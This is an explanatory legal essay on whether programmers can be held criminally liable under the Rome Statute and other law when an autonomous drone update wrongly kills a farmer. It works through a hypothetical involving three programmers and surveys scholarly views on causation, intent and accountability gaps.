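The farmer's family can sue the company that made the drone, but criminal liability usually falls on individuals. The International Criminal Court can try only human beings, so it could not try the company. Human Rights Watch (2015) predicted that programmers and manufacturers would probably escape liability. By May 2025 no prosecutor had brought a war-crimes case over an autonomous weapon or any other AI-enabled targeting system, as Bo (2025) notes in *Countering the “Humans vs. AWS” Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps*.

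Suppose three programmers worked on version 8, the update that tripled the drone's mistakes about tractors. Ines wrote the training code. She read in the test report that version 8 had passed every test, and had no way of knowing otherwise. Marek wrote that report. He had seen version 8 fail the regression test on farm vehicles, but he recorded a pass and released the update to meet a deadline. Petra read the reports from the field, which showed the error rate drifting upwards for several weeks as farmers hitched loaded trailers to their tractors for the harvest. She told nobody, and a drone then killed the farmer.

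To convict a programmer, a prosecutor would normally have to prove that the programmer's conduct caused the attack and that the programmer had the state of mind the crime requires.

### Linking a programmer to an attack

The most likely charge is attacking civilians, which courts have interpreted to include attacks that don't distinguish between civilians and military targets. Additional Protocol I requires that the attack cause death or serious injury, but under the Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, directing an attack against civilians is enough. In either case, the programmer worked in an office weeks before the drone attacked and far from the attack.

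Courts usually start by asking whether the harm would have happened without the accused's conduct, as Bo explains in *Are Programmers in or out of Control?* Version 8 makes three mistakes about tractors for every one that version 7 made. Even if it repeats all the old mistakes, the share of its mistakes that are new is

(3 − 1) / 3 ≈ 67%

There is therefore up to a one-in-three chance that version 7 would have attacked the farmer too, which could leave a criminal court with a reasonable doubt. Investigators could find out by running version 7 on the drone's last images, but if the drone didn't transmit them before it burned, the doubt may remain.

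This test also covers too many people, because the farmer would be alive if Ines had never written the training code. Courts therefore narrow it. Under the Model Penal Code, a template for American state laws, responsibility depends on whether the result was foreseeable. Under some German theories, it depends on whether the accused created or increased a risk that the law was meant to prevent. Bo suggests further limiting programmers' responsibility to risks that belong to their own function. A failed recognition test would fall within Marek's function, but not that of a colleague who programs the navigation.

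Bo argues that a programmer's control over a weapon begins in development and extends into its use, because decisions made in development shape how the weapon sees, moves and reacts. One objection is that a war crime must be connected to a conflict, while most programming happens before any conflict begins. Bo replies that programmers may upgrade a weapon during a conflict, and that their control continues when their earlier decisions take effect. The first reply is convincing for fleet retraining, since Marek released version 8 during a war for use in that war. The second is weaker, because someone who wrote a general image-recognition program five years earlier can't change what the drone does now, so it is a stretch to call this control.

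Events after the release may also break the causal link. Bo accepts that an enemy's changing tactics can make a weapon fail in ways that no programmer could foresee. The weapon's own learning is harder to classify. Under one theory that Bo discusses, a later event's effect on the link depends on whether it happened by chance or the accused contributed to it. On that theory, on-board learning would not automatically excuse the programmers who made it possible.

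A commander who sent the drones over farmland after reading Marek's false report did so partly because of Marek, so Marek is still causally linked to the result. If the commander knew about the failed test and sent the drones anyway, that link would be weaker and the commander might also face charges.

Bo assumes that programmers don't yet know enough about the reliability of their data to have a legal duty to check it. That assumption is becoming harder to defend, at least for known problems such as forgetting.

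### What the programmer must have known

Under Article 30 of the Rome Statute, the accused must have acted with both intent and knowledge, unless another rule applies. People intend an act if they mean to do it, and they intend a consequence if they mean to cause it or know that it will follow in the ordinary course of events. The accused must also have known the relevant circumstances, such as the fact that the people under attack were civilians.

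The table shows five possible states of mind for Marek when he released version 8.

| State of mind | What Marek thought |
|---|---|
| Direct intent | He wanted the drones to kill farmers |
| Knowledge that the result will follow | He didn't want farmers to die, but knew that they would |
| Dolus eventualis | He foresaw that farmers might die and accepted this for the sake of the deadline |
| Recklessness | He knew of a serious risk and ignored it, trusting that nothing would happen |
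| Negligence | He never thought about farmers, though a careful programmer would have |

Dolus eventualis means foreseeing that a crime may result and accepting that risk. Lawyers disagree about how much it differs from recklessness, and some treat the two as nearly the same.

Article 30 clearly covers the first two rows. Judges at the International Criminal Court have disagreed about the third, as Seixas-Nunes (2022) recounts in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Deploying States. Making Designers and Programmers Accountable*. In the case against the Congolese militia leader Thomas Lubanga, the pre-trial chamber accepted dolus eventualis but not recklessness. In 2009 the pre-trial chamber in the case against Jean-Pierre Bemba, another Congolese leader, rejected both. It held that the wording of Article 30 requires more than foreseeing that a result is possible.

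In a blog post, *What happened to the Lubanga Case?* (2022), Seixas-Nunes writes that *Lubanga* "opened the door" to greater responsibility for programmers. But the trial and appeals chambers in that case later followed the stricter *Bemba* reading, so dolus eventualis is probably not enough under the Rome Statute today.

Other courts have been less strict. The international tribunal for the former Yugoslavia accepted recklessness for indiscriminate attacks, though negligence does not suffice for these war crimes in either court. Bo warns that excluding both recklessness and dolus eventualis would rule out programmers' responsibility in most of the cases likely to arise, because few programmers want their weapons to kill civilians.

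A programmer who knows a weapon's error rate raises a new problem for the *Bemba* standard. Suppose that version 8 mistakes 3% of tractors for military trucks and attacks them, and that the fleet meets 200 tractors in a month. The chance of at least one such attack is

1 − 0.97^200 ≈ 99.8%

Marek could therefore be almost certain that the drones would attack some farmer, without knowing which one. A prosecutor could argue that he knew this would happen in the ordinary course of events. But version 7, with an error rate of 1%, would have an 87% chance of at least one such attack. If near-certainty across a whole fleet were enough to convict, releasing almost any imperfect weapon in large numbers could be a crime. A court would more likely ask whether anyone meant to direct the particular attack at civilians.

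### Accidents and errors

Article 57 of Additional Protocol I sets out the duty of constant care and the other precautions in attack. Seixas-Nunes argues that programmers who prepare an autonomous weapon for a mission share these duties. Commanders can't be expected to understand neural networks, so they depend on people who do.

This is a proposed reading of the treaty, and Seixas-Nunes concedes that the drafting history makes a broad reading debatable. The reading works best for a programmer who sets the permitted targets for tomorrow's operation. Marek's case is harder because he prepared an update for a whole campaign, with no particular attack in mind. Even if he broke a duty under Article 57, a prosecutor would still have to prove the elements of a war crime.

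In *Accountability and Liability for the Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2022), Seixas-Nunes distinguishes "accidents", which are violations involving human fault, from "errors", which the software makes by itself. Seixas-Nunes argues that programmers should be criminally responsible for accidents if they foresaw and accepted the risk, and that states should amend the Rome Statute to include this standard, known as dolus eventualis. Under this proposal, only the state that used the weapon should be responsible for errors.

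New reports can change an attack's classification even if the software stays the same, as in Kwik's Drone case. A drone's first attack on a tractor may be an error, but the next is an accident if a programmer has read about the first and knowingly let the drones continue.

The distinction has a serious weakness. Dolus eventualis requires the accused to have actually foreseen the risk, and a programmer who never opens the field reports may foresee nothing. *Accountability in Autonomous Combat* (Vuletić, 2025) proposes a new crime, Negligent Deployment of Autonomous Weapon Systems. A crime of negligence could cover people who should have known of the risk, but lawmakers would have to decide whether releasing an update counts as deployment.

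Proof would also be difficult. Seixas-Nunes wants learning algorithms to report the main facts behind a decision, which would help explain why the drone chose the tractor. But a prosecutor would need other evidence, such as Marek's test records and messages to colleagues, to show what he had accepted.

### Guilt through a shared criminal plan

Winter (2021) looks for another route in *The Accountability of Software Developers for War Crimes Involving Autonomous Weapons*. Helping someone else to commit a crime is already punishable, but the Yugoslavia tribunal required the help to be specifically directed at a particular crime, which programmers' work rarely is. Winter therefore turns to joint criminal enterprise, a doctrine that the same tribunal developed to deal with crimes by groups. Its extended form makes a member of a group responsible for a crime that went beyond the group's plan,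 on five conditions:

1. The members shared a criminal purpose.
2. One of them committed a crime outside that purpose.
3. The crime was a natural and foreseeable consequence of the plan.
4. The accused knew that it might happen.
5. The accused nevertheless made a significant contribution to the plan.

Suppose an army uses drones to drive an ethnic group out of a region. A programmer knows this and improves the drones' targeting, and a commander then uses the drones to kill some of the people who refuse to leave. The programmer could be guilty of those killings even if nobody had planned them. The prosecutor would not have to show that the killings depended on the programmer's work, which avoids much of the difficulty of proving causation.

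The doctrine fits the farmer's case badly. The army was helping to defend a neighbouring country, which is not a criminal purpose, and Winter acknowledges that a lawful plan that goes wrong is not enough. The doctrine also requires that somebody else committed a crime. If the commander honestly relied on Marek's report, there may be no such crime, in which case Marek could not be guilty under this doctrine even though he caused the mistake.

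Winter would presume that programmers in the armed forces could foresee violations arising from a shared criminal plan, and that general commercial programmers could not. Winter would make no presumption about defence contractors. A programmer's task would also matter, because someone who works on targeting is more likely to know its weaknesses than someone who works on fuel monitoring.

Another obstacle is that hundreds or thousands of people may contribute to a weapon's software. Winter proposes that states and companies keep lists of who contributed what, and that weapons carry recorders. Fleet retraining makes keeping such lists easier, because each release can have a record of who tested and approved it. But even with these records, several people's knowledge cannot be combined to establish that one of them had a guilty mind.

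The tribunals for Yugoslavia and Rwanda applied the extended form of joint criminal enterprise (JCE), but the International Criminal Court does not accept it. Critics have joked that JCE stands for "just convict everybody". Winter replies that the enforcement of international law against individuals has generally been too weak.

### Are some gaps tolerable?

The legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller is less troubled by a responsibility gap. In *The Concept of “The Human” in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2023), Heller points out that soldiers also make mistakes for which nobody is criminally responsible, such as attacking a vehicle they believe to be an enemy tank. On this view, the gap that autonomous weapons create matters only if it is larger than the existing one.

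In a hypothetical example, soldiers wrongly attack 30 targets in 1,000 engagements, and courts can convict someone in 3 of these cases. Nobody is held responsible for the other 27. If drones wrongly attack only 10 targets in the same number of engagements, more civilians survive, and the number of wrongful attacks for which nobody is held responsible falls from 27 to 10, even if courts never convict anyone.

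Bo objects that armies lack good statistics on human targeting errors, and that people and machines increasingly make targeting decisions together, so their mistakes are hard to separate. Calling a death a "mistake" can also hide failures in the way an army chooses its targets. Heller replies in *The Fetishization of "the Human" in the Critique of Autonomous Weapons* (2025) that psychological studies and records of soldiers' shooting accuracy make some comparison possible. A state that wants to use an autonomous weapon must show that the weapon would comply with the law at least as well as soldiers in the same situation. If the weapon learns, the state should have to show this again for each version, since one update could reverse the result.

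Heller's argument defends Ines well, because she made an honest mistake of the kind that soldiers make. It is a much weaker defence of Marek, who had more than a suspicion that the weapon might malfunction. By Heller's own account, a soldier whose missile malfunctions escapes responsibility only if the soldier did not suspect that it might.

Lawyers commonly treat criminal punishment as a last resort, for conduct that compensation, dismissal or regulation can't adequately address. Restraint also has a practical basis here, because testing depends on people recording and reporting failures, and programmers who fear prison for every fault may write less down. Prosecuting those who conceal a known danger is less likely to discourage reporting, because they have already stopped reporting honestly.

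Bo also warns that courts may blame the wrong person. As aircraft became more automated, responsibility for accidents tended to stay with the pilots. After an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, American accident investigators found failings by both the company and its safety driver. Prosecutors charged the driver but dropped the case against Uber. In the farmer's case, the soldier who launched the drone could be the easiest person to blame, despite knowing less about version 8 than Marek did.

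### Ines, Marek and Petra

| Programmer | Rome Statute today | Proposed amendment to include dolus eventualis | Extended joint criminal enterprise, which the International Criminal Court rejects |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ines** could not have known | Not guilty | Not guilty | Not guilty |
| **Marek** ignored a failed test | Probably not guilty, unless he knew that the attack would follow | Could be guilty if he accepted the risk and his release caused the attack | Not guilty without a shared criminal plan |
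| **Petra** stayed silent | Probably not guilty | Could be guilty if she accepted the risk, had a legal duty to act and could have prevented the attack | Not guilty without a shared criminal plan, and probably not even with one |

Marek's case depends on what he thought when he recorded the pass. If he wrote to a colleague that a few farmers' deaths were acceptable, the message would be strong evidence of dolus eventualis. If he sincerely believed that the army would keep the drones away from farms, he may have been only reckless or negligent. The failed test alone can't establish what he thought, though falsifying the result suggests that he understood its importance.

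Petra did nothing to make the drone more dangerous, so a prosecutor would have to rely on an omission. Bo explains that an omission can count as causing harm if the person had a legal duty to prevent that harm. The court then has to ask what would have happened if she had given a warning. Suppose the army needs three days to withdraw an update and the farmer died on Friday. A warning could have saved him if Petra understood the reports on Monday, but it would have come too late if she understood them only on Thursday.

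The Rome Statute has no general rule on omissions. Its rule on commanders' responsibility for their subordinates doesn't cover Petra, because she commands nobody and a drone is not legally a subordinate. Bo expects the law to focus more on failures to supervise or intervene as machines make more decisions. Winter's basis for liability probably wouldn't apply to Petra even if the army had a criminal plan, because silent approval counts against leaders but not against easily replaced employees.

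National criminal law may be a greater threat to Marek. In Germany, for example, willingly taking the risk of causing death is enough for manslaughter, and negligent homicide is a separate offence. It is unclear how a court would apply these ordinary crimes to a death in a military operation abroad. Bo thinks a programmer's negligence can lead to criminal responsibility for a death on the road, but not for one in war.
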